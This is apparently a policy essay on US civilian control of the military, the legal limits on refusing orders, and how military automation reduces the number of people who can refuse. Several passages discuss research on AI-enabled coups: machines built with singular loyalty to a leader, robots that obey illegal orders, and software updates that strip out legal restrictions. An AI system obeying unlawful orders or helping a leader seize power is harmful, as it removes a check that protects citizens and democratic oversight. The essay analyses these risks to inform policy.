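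By Handy's test, civilian control was strong, because the Secretary and the chiefs wanted different things and the Secretary got his way. The chiefs might not have improved the Iraq plan. Shinseki's figure concerned the occupation, not the invasion, and Franks may have agreed with much of what Rumsfeld wanted. But the episode resembles McNamara's exclusion of the chiefs more than the military takeover of civilian decisions that Bourne feared. To get his way, a determined Secretary needed the President's support and the cooperation of one combatant commander. He could use the power that Congress took from the services as much as any general could.

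### The Act and everything else that changed

Of these episodes, Powell's tenure comes closest to an experiment that can separate the causes, because he was Chairman under the same law for both Cheney and Aspin. Cheney had the President's confidence and could overrule Schwarzkopf when he needed to. Aspin served a President who, as Kohn put it, had less experience and credibility in military affairs than any since the 1920s. The large difference between Powell's relationships with the two Secretaries must come from something other than the statute.

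The effects of the end of the Cold War are harder to separate from those of the Act, because it came only a few years later. Handy found that civilians supervised operations more closely when a mistake might widen the war, as in Vietnam, where China might have come in. The wars of the 1990s were smaller, and a President could pay less attention to them. The military also had to shrink and take on unfamiliar missions, which gave officers and civilians more to quarrel about. Some of the friction that Kohn recorded would probably have occurred under the 1958 law too.

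Nobody can measure how much the 1986 Act changed civilian control, because there is no comparable United States that kept the old law. The record is also uneven. Quarrels produce leaks, memoirs and hearings, but a Secretary who signs the Joint Staff's draft without questioning it leaves almost no evidence. None of these episodes involved an American combatant commander who defied a direct order from the President or the Secretary, so they provide evidence about influence but very little about what would happen if a commander refused to obey.

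Of the causes of weaker civilian control, the Act deserves a definite share of the blame only for the weakness of the civilian staffs. Ethics rules, short terms in office and the policy office's rotation of its staff also did damage, but none of them came from the 1986 law. The law required the services to send better officers to the Joint Staff and ordered cuts in the Pentagon's headquarters staffs, including the Secretary's. It made no comparable effort to improve the civilians who would have to argue with those officers. Congress could correct this without altering the chain of command by paying for a larger, more experienced staff for the Secretary and keeping its members in one subject long enough to learn it.

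## Why orders have needed many willing people, and what automation changes

The 1986 Act determines who may give an order, but people still have to carry it out. When the head of Central Command sends a destroyer to attack a missile battery, he depends on his staff, an admiral, a captain and a crew of about three hundred. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, tell an inspector general or a member of Congress what is going on, or leave the service when their time is up. Congress did not write this check into the Act, but could take it for granted because in 1986 nobody could run a fleet or an army without a great many people.

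The check applies to a President or a Secretary of Defense as much as to a commander, since the same people carry out their orders. It is also crude, because troops can obstruct a lawful order they dislike as easily as an illegal one. A country whose soldiers did this routinely would lose control of its army, so military law tries to limit refusal to a few clear cases.

### When a subordinate must refuse

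A service member who willfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command in time of war can face the death penalty under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice.

The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, reprints that article along with rules on refusal from the Defense Department's Law of War Manual. The manual cites firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order, but it does not require troops to screen orders for questionable legal points. If an officer tells a gunner that a building is an enemy headquarters, the gunner may rely on that statement unless he knows it is false.

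A superior's order is no defense for a crime if the accused knew the order was illegal, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley under this rule for his part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. As War on the Rocks recounts, the court found that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known that slaughtering defenseless civilians was illegal. The rule did not protect the villagers, because too few people refused to take part in the killing.

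Most doubtful orders are much less clear than that one. In *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, Dan Maurer (2026), who has advised on orders as a military lawyer, found no exact definition of an unlawful order in military law and no separate crime of failing to disobey one. He gives the example of a drone operator whose superiors tell him to strike a boat that allegedly carries drugs. The order comes down the normal chain of command, relates to a military mission and does not violate the operator's own rights. Nothing in the official description of a lawful order would give him a reason to refuse, although most expert commentators have concluded that such strikes are illegal.

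The legal risk of refusing also depends on rank. Article 90 covers commands from a superior commissioned officer, and the main alternative covers orders from a member of the armed forces, but the President and the Secretary of Defense are civilians. Maurer (2024), in *Governing Military Norm-Defiance in a Norm-Defying Presidency*, concludes that convicting a senior officer of disobeying either of them under these articles would be nearly impossible, even if the order was lawful. Prosecutors could try a charge such as dereliction of duty, but he thinks that would be a stretch. A combatant commander who refuses the President therefore mostly risks losing his job, while a sailor who refuses the captain risks prison. Very few officers have this much legal room to refuse, and the President can replace them with others who will comply.

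Troops who refuse together take a further risk, because Article 94 makes it mutiny to refuse orders in concert with the intent to override lawful military authority. Mutiny also carries a possible death sentence. A crew would have a good defense if the order was plainly illegal, but if they were only fairly sure it was illegal, the risk of this charge would give them good reason not to discuss it among themselves.

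Officers can legally refuse an order only if it is illegal, so refusal doesn't help against orders that are lawful but harmful. In *The Discipline of Refusal*, Shulkitas (2026) worries about lawful acts that together damage the constitutional system, such as emergency deployments that Congress never intended or loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel decisions. He proposes that the officer submit a written concern to the commander, send a copy to an inspector general, and leave the decision with the commander. One officer usually sees only a fragment of events, but an inspector general with twenty such letters might see a pattern. Federal law already protects lawful communications of this kind with inspectors general and Congress.

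### What troops say, and what they have done

Most American troops seem to know that their duty to the law comes before orders. UMass Amherst (2025) reported that 80 percent of 818 active-duty service members polled understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders. Only 9 percent of respondents to the June 2025 poll said that they would "obey any order," according to Katie Couric Media's *Just Follow Orders or Obey the Law?*. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the laboratory that ran the poll, called it "a murkier question" whether they would actually disobey.

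Senior officers may claim more discretion than the law gives them. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation* describes an anonymous survey of 221 officers at three war colleges, about three-quarters of them from the Army. Most thought that officers should exercise moral judgment when needed. An older survey of more than 700 paratroopers, which Maurer cites, found a more orthodox pattern, in which the soldiers most committed to the military were the most willing to accept legal but immoral orders and the most opposed to obeying definitely illegal ones.

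The boat strikes show how service members act, which is better evidence than how they answer surveys. The United States carried out at least 35 strikes in 2025 on boats that it said were carrying drugs. Senior military lawyers objected, according to Maurer, and the head of Southern Command, who had expressed reservations, retired early, but the strikes went ahead. In September 2026 a United Nations expert said that they might be war crimes (Campbell, 2026, *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes*).

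This shows that people can object and leave without stopping anything. It does not prove that the check has failed, since the legality of the strikes was in dispute and troops may presume that an order is lawful. More troops have at least been asking for advice. The GI Rights Hotline, which counsels service members, has averaged about 320 calls a month since March 2026, up from about 150 (De La Garza, 2026, *Calls to military hotline hit record*), though that is still a tiny number for a force of more than a million.

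### What soldiers expect of one another

A person deciding whether to refuse an order also has to guess what everyone else will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this problem in coups for his book *Seizing Power*. He collected 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants.

Singh argues that a coup resembles a coordination game, in which each player does best by making the same choice as the others. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, and they especially do not want to end up on the losing side, so they tend to support whichever side they think the rest of the army will support, even if they dislike it. Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.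 In Moscow in 1991, the leaders of the coup had far more force than their opponents, but they canceled an attack on the parliament after they came to believe that their troops would not obey.

The same logic helps to protect a stable democracy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, explains that American troops are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect other troops to be loyal too. An officer ordered to close Congress by force would expect most of his colleagues to refuse, so refusing would look safer than obeying. But if he came to think that everyone else was going along, he might too. The protection depends partly on each soldier's conscience and partly on this shared expectation, which could disappear much faster than conscience.

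Danny Orbach, a historian of failed coups, thinks Singh took this argument too far. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases came from Ghana, and he left out everything before 1950. In Japan in February 1936, army leaders seemed divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to put it down. After that, nobody with influence could support it. Crowds and opposition parties helped to defeat the Turkish coup of 2016, although Singh had argued that civilians hardly matter. The Japanese case may be easier to reconcile with Singh's theory than Orbach allows, because officers who all revered the emperor could predict from his order what the others would do. In the United States, the Constitution might let officers predict one another's actions in the same way, as long as people agreed on what it required.

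### The argument about loyal machines

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar asked what would happen if leaders no longer needed soldiers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research institute Forethought, begins by observing that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to administer the country, and workers to keep the economy going. This dependence spreads power among many people, regardless of the constitution.

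Advanced AI could do this work instead. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human employees, but engineers could build machines that put one person's orders above everything else, which the authors call singular loyalty. A leader with enough of these machines would not need to persuade soldiers or worry about what they expected one another to do. Replacing the soldiers would also remove human reluctance to carry out illegal orders, which the authors consider a crucial check on power throughout history.

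Forethought does not assume that machines will be loyal to leaders by default. It expects pressure to make military systems follow the law, because many people will scrutinize them. But a country might still build machines that obey its leader. A head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to want them. It is also difficult to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and a country that fears an imminent war may deploy the machines before this is resolved.

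In one of their scenarios, the military buys robots that engineers have trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some situations, the robots then obey his illegal orders. This scenario is more believable than a conspiracy because nobody has to plan a coup when the robots are designed. The design might also be legal in the United States. Davidson told AXRP that it would go against the clear intention of the Constitution, but he was not confident that the text ruled it out.

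The argument is limited to machines that can fully replace soldiers and outperform top human experts, which Forethought described in April 2025 as far beyond the systems of the time. Uncrewed units also still employ many people. Forethought replies that the danger does not require a fully automated military, because past coups have succeeded with a small part of the army while the rest stood aside. But the human part of the army would still have to stand aside, and whether it did would depend on the expectations that Singh describes.

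A more basic difficulty is that people do not always refuse orders. If troops will carry out almost any order that comes with a legal memorandum, replacing them with machines removes less of a check than the authors suggest. How much it removes depends on how many people an order needs, how likely each is to refuse, and what happens to those who do.

### A small model of compliance

A simple model illustrates this, though its refusal rates are invented. Suppose an order takes effect only if *k* people all comply, and each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The order then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*.

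| Kind of order | Chance that each person refuses | Success with two people | Success with fifty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly unlawful | 0.3 | 49% | About 1 in 56 million |
| Doubtful | 0.02 | 96% | 36% |
| Ordinary | 0.001 | 99.8% | 95% |

A group of fifty distinguishes plainly unlawful orders from ordinary ones much better than any of its members. Each person in the first row has only a 30 percent chance of refusing a plainly unlawful order, yet the order almost never gets past all fifty. They would still let an ordinary order through 95 percent of the time. Two people with the same chance of refusing would let the plainly unlawful order through about half the time. To be as reliable as the fifty, each of the two would have to refuse it more than 99.9 percent of the time.

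The figure of 1 in 56 million is not credible, however, partly because the model requires all fifty people to comply, and most military units have people to spare. If an order needed any forty of the fifty, a plainly unlawful one would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

Replacing people who refuse weakens the check further. Fifty people let the doubtful order through 36 percent of the time, but if the commander can replace each refuser once, with someone equally likely to refuse, the order succeeds 98 percent of the time. It now fails only if two people in a row refuse at the same post, and the chance of that at each post is 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. On average, only one of the original fifty refuses, so the commander has to find one new person, which he could probably do without anybody outside the unit noticing.

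For the plainly unlawful order, allowing one replacement for each post raises the chance of success to only about 1 percent. About fifteen of the original fifty people would refuse, and a commander who suddenly needed fifteen replacements would have a hard time hiding it. With only two people in the chain, allowing one replacement for each raises the chance of success from 49 to 83 percent, and the commander would need at most two new people.

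Reporting works differently because it takes only one person. If each of fifty people has a 5 percent chance of telling an inspector general or Congress about an order, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. With two people it is under 10 percent. Replacing someone does not take back what he has already reported, and it may give him a reason to talk. A report will often come too late to stop an attack that is over in an hour, but it can stop a second attack or a campaign that lasts for months. Automation may therefore deprive civilians and Congress of much information, even when nobody would have refused the order.

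The fifty can include people who are not sailors or soldiers. If machines take over the crew's work, the people who program, maintain and supply the machines may also be able to refuse. But most of them do their work long before anyone gives the order, and they may never learn what it was. In the model, they count only if carrying out the order still requires something from them.

### People who comply or refuse together

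The least realistic assumption in the model is that people decide independently. Suppose instead that everyone waits for the same legal opinion on the plainly unlawful order, and that the opinion is equally likely to be favorable or unfavorable. Each person refuses with probability 0.01 if it is favorable and 0.59 if it is unfavorable. The average chance of refusal is still 0.3, but all fifty people now comply about 30 percent of the time, because the opinion is favorable half the time and they all comply in 61 percent of those cases. If everyone always followed the opinion, fifty people would be no better a check than one.

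Maurer thinks, from experience, that troops are less likely to question an order if it comes from someone of much higher rank, if the task is routine, and if they trust the person who gave it and assume that lawyers have reviewed it. He knows of no study that has tested this. An order from the President about a familiar kind of mission would meet all of these conditions at once for everyone in the chain of command.

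A leader who wants compliance may gain more from choosing the lawyers than from choosing the troops, because a single legal opinion can discourage refusals. ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?* reports that a classified Justice Department memorandum on the boat strikes makes it extremely difficult for service members to refuse. Troops with doubts can consult a military lawyer, but Secretary Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025.

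Shared judgment can also make refusal harder to overcome. If fifty people refuse an order because it is obviously criminal, their replacements will probably refuse for the same reason, unless the commander can find people who do not care. Replacement works best against the occasional refuser whose colleagues do not share his scruples. Shared judgment therefore offers some protection against orders to commit massacres, but much less against orders whose legality people dispute.

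The problem of shared judgment is most extreme with machines. A thousand boats that run the same software and receive the same data will respond to an order in the same way, so they provide no more of a check on it than one boat would. If they all refused, which they might, sending for more of the same boats would not help the commander, but he could have the software changed, and that might take only a few people.

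### Machines that obey only lawful orders

A machine could be better than a soldier at refusing unlawful orders, since it has no career to protect and no fear of a court-martial. The Forethought paper recommends building military systems that follow the law, though how much this would help depends on who gives the unlawful order.

A general who has turned against the President can tell human troops that the President has approved his plans, or appeal to the loyalty they feel after serving under him for years. Engineers could build an automated force that carries out an order only if it can trace the authority for it to the President or the Secretary. That force would stop obeying the general as soon as the Secretary relieved him, however much his staff admired him. Automation could therefore make a disloyal general considerably weaker against his civilian superiors than he is today.

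This safeguard would not stop an illegal order from the President, because the order would come from the right person. The machine would have to judge the order's content, which is much harder than checking who sent it. Maurer found that even people have no exact definition of an unlawful order to work from. A programmer would need one. Forethought notes that existing military systems follow instructions and leave legal compliance to human operators. It also warns that a leader with good AI of his own could use it to write legal justifications that persuade the machines.

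Militaries also have a legitimate reason to hesitate. A machine that refused one lawful order in a hundred might lose a battle, and commanders would demand that someone make it more obedient. Shulkitas thinks that a force too quick to refuse is as dangerous as one that will obey any order, and the same would be true of machines. Engineers will probably build the easier safeguard first. If they stop there, automated forces will be better protected than human forces against rebellious generals, but worse protected against a President or a Secretary who gives illegal orders.

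### How much of this the 1986 Act is responsible for

Most of the danger from automation would exist without Goldwater-Nichols. Every military hierarchy has a few people at the top and many at the bottom, and automation removes the people at the bottom whatever the country's command law. The 1958 law had also taken operational command away from the services on paper, so Congress had accepted the principle of a short chain of command long before 1986.

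The 1986 Act removed the informal influence that the services had kept. Suppose this influence amounted to five more people who had to go along with an order, which is a generous estimate. In a force that needs fifty people, removing five hardly matters, because a plainly unlawful order would still have only about one chance in nine million of getting past the other forty-five. In an automated force that needs seven, removing five would raise the order's chance of success from 8 percent to 49 percent. The Act's effect could therefore have been negligible for forty years and still become important once few other people are needed to carry out an order.

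Even that probably overstates how much the service chiefs could check the President. They never had a legal veto over his orders, and even before 1986 he could have bypassed them. They also used their influence mainly to protect their services' interests, as Admiral King did over steel, and there is little reason to think they would have been unusually alert to illegal orders. Five chiefs who met as a committee and preferred unanimity would also have been far from independent of one another.

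The Act may have contributed more by making subordinates easier to replace, since a combatant commander can now suspend an admiral whom the Navy would once have protected. In the model, easy replacement raised the chance of success from 36 to 98 percent, a larger change than losing a few senior officers would make in a crewed force. With automated boats, the commander could also leave the admiral out of the chain of command. Both powers increase the commander's control over subordinates but add little to his power over the President, who can remove him. The President gains from them only if the commander cooperates or is replaced by someone who will.

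Repealing the Act would be a poor remedy. If Congress returned operational command to the services, the Chief of Naval Operations would command boats that his own service had bought, programmed and staffed, ending the division between supplying forces and using them. Later laws, which the 1986 Act did not require, made exceptions to that division for Special Operations Command and Cyber Command.

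## How many people automated forces still need

The argument about loyal machines assumes that a leader could use force with the help of very few people. As of late 2026, no large military force can operate with so few. Uncrewed units employ pilots, mechanics, analysts and programmers, sometimes in greater numbers than the crewed units they replace. But people can be necessary to a force and still have no practical way to stop an order. Automation has so far done little to reduce the total number of people a force needs, but it has done much more to reduce the number at the controls when a weapon fires.

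### The Reaper

The MQ-9 Reaper is a drone that the Air Force uses for surveillance and strikes. A pilot and a sensor operator on the ground make up its basic crew. Keeping one Reaper in the air around the clock took more than 150 people in 2023, according to Lieutenant General Tony Bauernfeind, then head of Air Force Special Operations Command, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFSOC Wants MQ-9 Reapers to Act As ‘Capital Ships’ For Smaller Drones*. The number does not seem to have fallen much. *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, gives a figure of up to 150 to 200 people for each of the older types of drone, including maintenance, piloting and targeting crews.

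Most of these people never touch the controls. An older Air Force count for the Global Hawk, a larger surveillance drone, was about 260 people per patrol, including some 160 imagery analysts, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*.

Drones are hard to compare fairly with crewed aircraft. In *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* (2018), an Air Force general named Kwast said crewed aviation needs roughly 1.5 people per aircraft, while operating one drone takes about ten at any given time. The 1.5 presumably covers only aircrew, since a fighter needs mechanics too, so it shouldn't be compared with the 150. The gap would also be smaller per hour of flight, because a drone can stay up after its pilot's shift ends, when a fresh crew on the ground takes over. Still, taking the pilot out of the cockpit did not reduce the number of people needed, and it probably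 increased it.

Automation has removed one group, the separate crew that Reapers used to need near the runway for takeoff and landing. The aircraft can now do both automatically.

### Drone units in Ukraine and Russia

Small drones are much cheaper than Reapers, but they also need a lot of people. The most common strike drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. RSI Europe, a drone manufacturer, describes a team of three: the pilot, a navigator who receives target data and directs the pilot, and an explosives engineer who arms the drone. Flying six drones at once takes six of these teams, plus at least one reconnaissance team of two or three people to find targets.

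About 80,000 Ukrainians worked in drone operations in spring 2026, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?*. Pilots and commanders told the newspaper that 25,000 to 40,000 people were flying drones in combat. Ukraine's separate drone branch was recruiting about twice as many people for other jobs as for flying drones. The commander of that branch estimated that Russia's drone personnel rose from 86,000 in January to 114,000 by May 1, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says*.

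The staffing of Russia's elite Rubicon drone units is known in detail. Two analysts, Rob Lee and Dmytro Putiata, worked out the organization of a standard Rubicon detachment, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* summarizes:

| Part of the detachment | Authorized people |
|---|---|
| Strike units, with 54 teams | 247 |
| Repair, ordnance, transport, signals and medical | 124 |
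| Reconnaissance and counter-drone units | 64 |
| Headquarters | 39 |
| Total | 474 |

This comes to almost nine people for each strike team. The detachment is the size of a battalion, so it does not look much smaller than the artillery battalion that might otherwise do its work. Its authorized strength has grown from 149 people in April 2025 to 474. Many detachments are probably well short of that number, since Rubicon has filled about 5,000 of its 9,000 posts.

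These totals are weaker evidence against the premise than they seem. An army at war uses any labor it saves to launch more drones, so its headcount can rise even as each strike takes fewer people. One Rubicon detachment at full strength might make over 100 successful strikes a day, according to a crude estimate that assumes it can find enough targets. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, also concludes that drones have let small formations have an effect out of proportion to their size.

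A leader who wanted to misuse force would not need 114,000 people either. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of a military could be enough for a coup if the other nine-tenths did nothing. The argument depends on how many people a few units need, and how many of those people could refuse.

### One person, several vehicles

On December 6, 2023, a pilot and a sensor operator in New Mexico controlled three Reapers at once, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The demonstration lasted about 30 minutes, according to SOFX, a special operations news site. By 2026, the magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* listed control of up to three aircraft by a single operator among the Reaper's capabilities.

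Such ratios warrant caution. Years earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force had a console in Nevada from which one pilot could handle four Predators, the Reaper's predecessor. Yet Bauernfeind said in 2023 that the Reaper's control system was essentially the one from the 1990s. According to the RUSI commentary, even one operator per drone was unusual outside Ukraine in 2026, because most uncrewed systems needed several.

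Ukraine has gone further because it is short of soldiers. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber unit, uses route-planning software to let one pilot run a raid by up to five heavy drones. The drones fly the route by themselves, which can take more than 25 minutes each way, and the pilot connects to each one for a few minutes to line up its strike. The old Predator console also automated the flying and waiting but left the attack to a person. A sensor operator could watch a site alone, but the pilot took over for an airstrike.

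One person who handles five attacks is a much weaker check than five people who handle one each, even if the rest of the unit stays the same size. Suppose ten (an invented figure) of the 150 people behind each Reaper patrol are pilots and sensor operators working in shifts. Three patrols need 450 people, including thirty aircrew. If one crew at a time controls all three aircraft, ten aircrew are enough and the total falls to 430, a drop of less than 5 percent. But the number of people at the controls at any moment falls from six to two.

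The Air Force wants to make it routine for one operator to control several drones at once. It has lost at least 45 Reapers since its campaign against Iran began in February 2026, and it is hurrying to buy a cheaper successor, according to Breaking Defense's *After ‘concerning’ losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster*. Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the service's chief modernization officer, expects to field at least 180 of the new drones, and officials hope to field them at scale within three years. Niemi wants operators to control them with a mouse and keyboard, through an interface that works for different designs.

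Fighter aircraft are changing more slowly. The Air Force plans to have more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, by the end of its current multiyear budget plan. But Air Force Times (2026) reported that the service's latest budget request also includes 38 crewed F-35As and far more money for the crewed F-47 than for the drones that would accompany it. Human pilots will therefore fly near many of these drones for years.

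### The new military jobs

The Pentagon also plans for people to remain in automated forces. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, he said that each military department was phasing in new occupational specialties for autonomy. The services use these job categories to train, assign and promote people. He said the military needed "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters," according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

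The Army inducted its first ten robotics technicians in October, under a specialty, 390A, that had been in preparation since 2024. These warrant officers program, build and repair robotic systems and help integrate them into combat, according to Fletcher (2026) in *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*. Similarly, Ukraine had no formal specialty for drone operators before the war expanded, but now has separate specialties for operating and supporting particular types of drone, according to Molloy in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*.

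A service would be unlikely to build a career path for jobs it expected to disappear in a few years. The specialties also keep the services in control of the technicians' careers. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth said each service would also set up a component command for the new organization.

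A robotics technician is an officer who advises a commander on how to use a machine and can also reprogram it, skills that are usually separate. Such an officer may know what the mission is and be able to stop it. The same skills could also help a commander who wanted to get around a restriction, because with a few of these technicians on his staff, he would depend less on programmers who work elsewhere and report to someone else.

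### Who could stop an order

The people an uncrewed force needs have leverage over an order only if they know enough to object and can act in time. Few of them meet both conditions.

| Group | What they usually know | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots and operators | The target, as the sensors show it | The attack stops, unless someone else takes control |
| Analysts and planners | Often more about the target than the pilot | They can delay or warn, but they do not control the weapon |
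| Mechanics, loaders and suppliers | Little about any one mission | Vehicles already launched carry on, but later missions suffer |
| Programmers | Usually nothing about the mission | Little changes at first, though later every vehicle may be affected |

Pilots and operators are in the best position to refuse, but remote control makes them easier to replace. The pilot of a crewed bomber who refuses to attack can fly it home, but if a Reaper pilot refuses, another crew can take over the aircraft in flight, as crews already do when a shift ends. Niemi's common interface would increase the number of possible replacements. The pilot may also lack the information to object. According to RSI Europe, the pilot in an FPV team may never see the target and trusts the navigator's directions.

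Pilots' skill gives them some protection against being replaced. LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank, cites an estimate that a pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 percent of a mission's success. In one Ukrainian brigade, a new pilot typically flies under supervision for about three months after flight school before he can fly most missions alone. A commander who loses his best pilots therefore cannot replace them quickly, though software that finds and hits targets by itself would make their skill matter less.

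Operators may also end up working alone. Bauernfeind's command imagined people controlling a Reaper and several smaller drones from their home base or from a hotel room on the other side of the world. In the coups Singh studied, soldiers decided what to do by watching one another, which an operator alone in a hotel room could not do.

Analysts may be the most likely to notice that a supposed command post is a school, but their work is getting faster. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, Bauernfeind's successor, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that his command had cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it "from hours to seconds" by pairing AI with trained people (Conley (2026), in *Statement for the Record*). This makes strikes more effective and may save American lives. But an analyst who has ten seconds instead of two hours keeps his job and loses most of his chance to object,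 because he can't question a colleague or call a lawyer and can do little more than accept or reject what the software shows.

Mechanics and suppliers are numerous, and automation does not always reduce their work. An officer in Ukraine's Nemesis drone brigade warned that launching drones automatically from ground robots takes more people. If mechanics and suppliers refused to work, some weapons would be affected sooner than others. FPV teams often use 10 to 15 drones a day, so they would stop almost at once if nobody armed the next one. A Reaper already in the air with its missiles would not be affected until it landed.

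A single mechanic's refusal rarely matters, because others can do the work. Conley testified that the Air Force considers a unit healthy with 80 percent of its people, so units can function with many posts empty. To have an effect, mechanics would have to learn what the mission was and then refuse as a group, risking a mutiny charge.

Software teams have the widest reach. Two RUSI analysts quoted in the institute's commentary think a drone needs new software, sensors and radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures. Most Ukrainian developers send technicians to the front to gather information and make upgrades, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. If these people stopped work, the force would become less effective over weeks or months, too slowly to prevent an attack the same night.

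A software team could send out an update that disabled every vehicle at once, or one that removed a legal restriction from all of them. A leader with bad intentions would have reason to fear a team of twenty programmers and to want to control it, and the team would be small enough for him to choose its members himself. Programmers who work for a company can at least resign without facing a court-martial, but there may be fewer of them to resign if AI takes over more of the programming.

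### Holding ground

Machines have made much less progress at doing the work of infantry. Molloy cites an assessment that tactical drones inflict about 80 percent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine, but holding ground is a separate task. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, found that Ukraine had relied on drones to make up for too few recruits, and that the shortage of soldiers had left its defenses weak. Russian soldiers slipped through the gaps in groups of two to five. The Ukrainian units that Watling studied used drones to isolate and weaken enemy positions, but they still had to close with the enemy and clear the ground.

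Ground robots carry supplies, and some carry weapons, but they have trouble with cratered dirt roads. One Ukrainian manufacturer's robots drive themselves only across short stretches where the radio link fails, and then the operator takes over again. Ukraine has not managed to replace its infantry with machines, though it has about as strong a reason to do so as any country could.

Occupation is even harder to automate, because soldiers who control a city have to search houses, guard prisoners, run checkpoints and judge whether a frightened driver is a threat. Shinseki's troop estimate for Iraq was for this kind of work. A drone can watch a street or kill someone in it, but it cannot yet do most of these jobs.

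Surveillance and long-range air strikes therefore come closest to meeting the argument's condition, because one or two people may soon control several aircraft and a commander can replace those people mid-flight. FPV units are further from meeting it because each drone still needs a team, though raids like those of Lasar's Group are moving in the same direction. Infantry and occupation forces do not come close.

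A coup in the next few years would still need people to enter buildings, detain opponents and police the streets afterward. Drones could reduce the number of people needed by protecting them and threatening any troops sent to stop them. Even partial automation of air strikes could therefore help a President or general whom most soldiers would refuse to follow.

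## The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and set October 1, 2027, as the target date for establishing it. A four-star officer would lead it with what Hegseth called "service-like authorities," meaning some of a service's control over equipment, budgets and training. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command already have such powers over forces made up mostly of people, while the new commander would have them over machines that might one day need few operators. At the end of 2026, the command's most important features were still undecided.

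### From a regional unit to a twelfth command

The name first appeared at Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America. In April 2026 its head, General Francis Donovan, ordered the creation of an autonomous warfare command of his own. It would use uncrewed and partly autonomous systems against drug cartels and in disaster relief, according to the Department of War's *Southcom Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*. ("Department of War" is a secondary name for the Defense Department.)

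Although it is called a command, Donovan's unit fits the division of work in the 1986 act. He was organizing forces for missions he already had, and he planned to ask the services and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group what expertise and equipment the unit needed. The unit may still matter a good deal in practice, because if uncrewed systems take over work such as the boat strikes, fewer people will be in a position to raise doubts. Donovan's predecessor had expressed reservations about the strikes before he retired early.

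The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops drones, AI and the software that coordinates them. The Pentagon launched it in 2025 as a successor to Replicator, a Biden-era effort to field cheap, disposable autonomous systems in large numbers within two years. It placed the group in Special Operations Command, which could move quickly, work across the services and use flexible purchasing powers, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. This applied an exception that Congress had made for commandos to a much broader program.

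The administration requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, put the group's previous funding at $225.9 million, so the request was about 240 times as large. It was also almost four times what Special Operations Command received in 2023.

On April 29 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command of autonomous warfare." A sub-unified command is a permanent joint headquarters inside a combatant command, as U.S. Forces Korea is inside Pacific Command. It takes its authority from the parent command and reports to it. The Pentagon declined to say whether Hegseth meant Donovan's unit, and Southern Command's announcement had not made this clear either, as DefenseScoop noted. Lawyers at Inside Government Contracts thought Special Operations Command was a more likely parent.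 Under that command, the new headquarters would have had a four-star superior and an assistant secretary overseeing matters such as money and equipment, however weakly. A separate combatant command would have no four-star superior, and it would have no such assistant secretary unless someone provided for one.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a larger organization. On June 11 it released a summary of a defense bill that would let the Pentagon create a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. Members had also considered creating a new military service or leaving the job to the existing services and commands, in a debate that a congressional official called "very long, very spirited and very useful," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the commander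 would have special powers over testing and limited powers to buy equipment. The committee described the provision as "permitting the establishment" of the command, so the Pentagon could have declined to create it.

### The manager for uncrewed systems

On June 29, without waiting for Congress, Hegseth signed a memorandum that put most uncrewed programs under one manager, and the Pentagon released it on July 1, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. The manager, called the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. His office already holds many of the powers that the new command might inherit.

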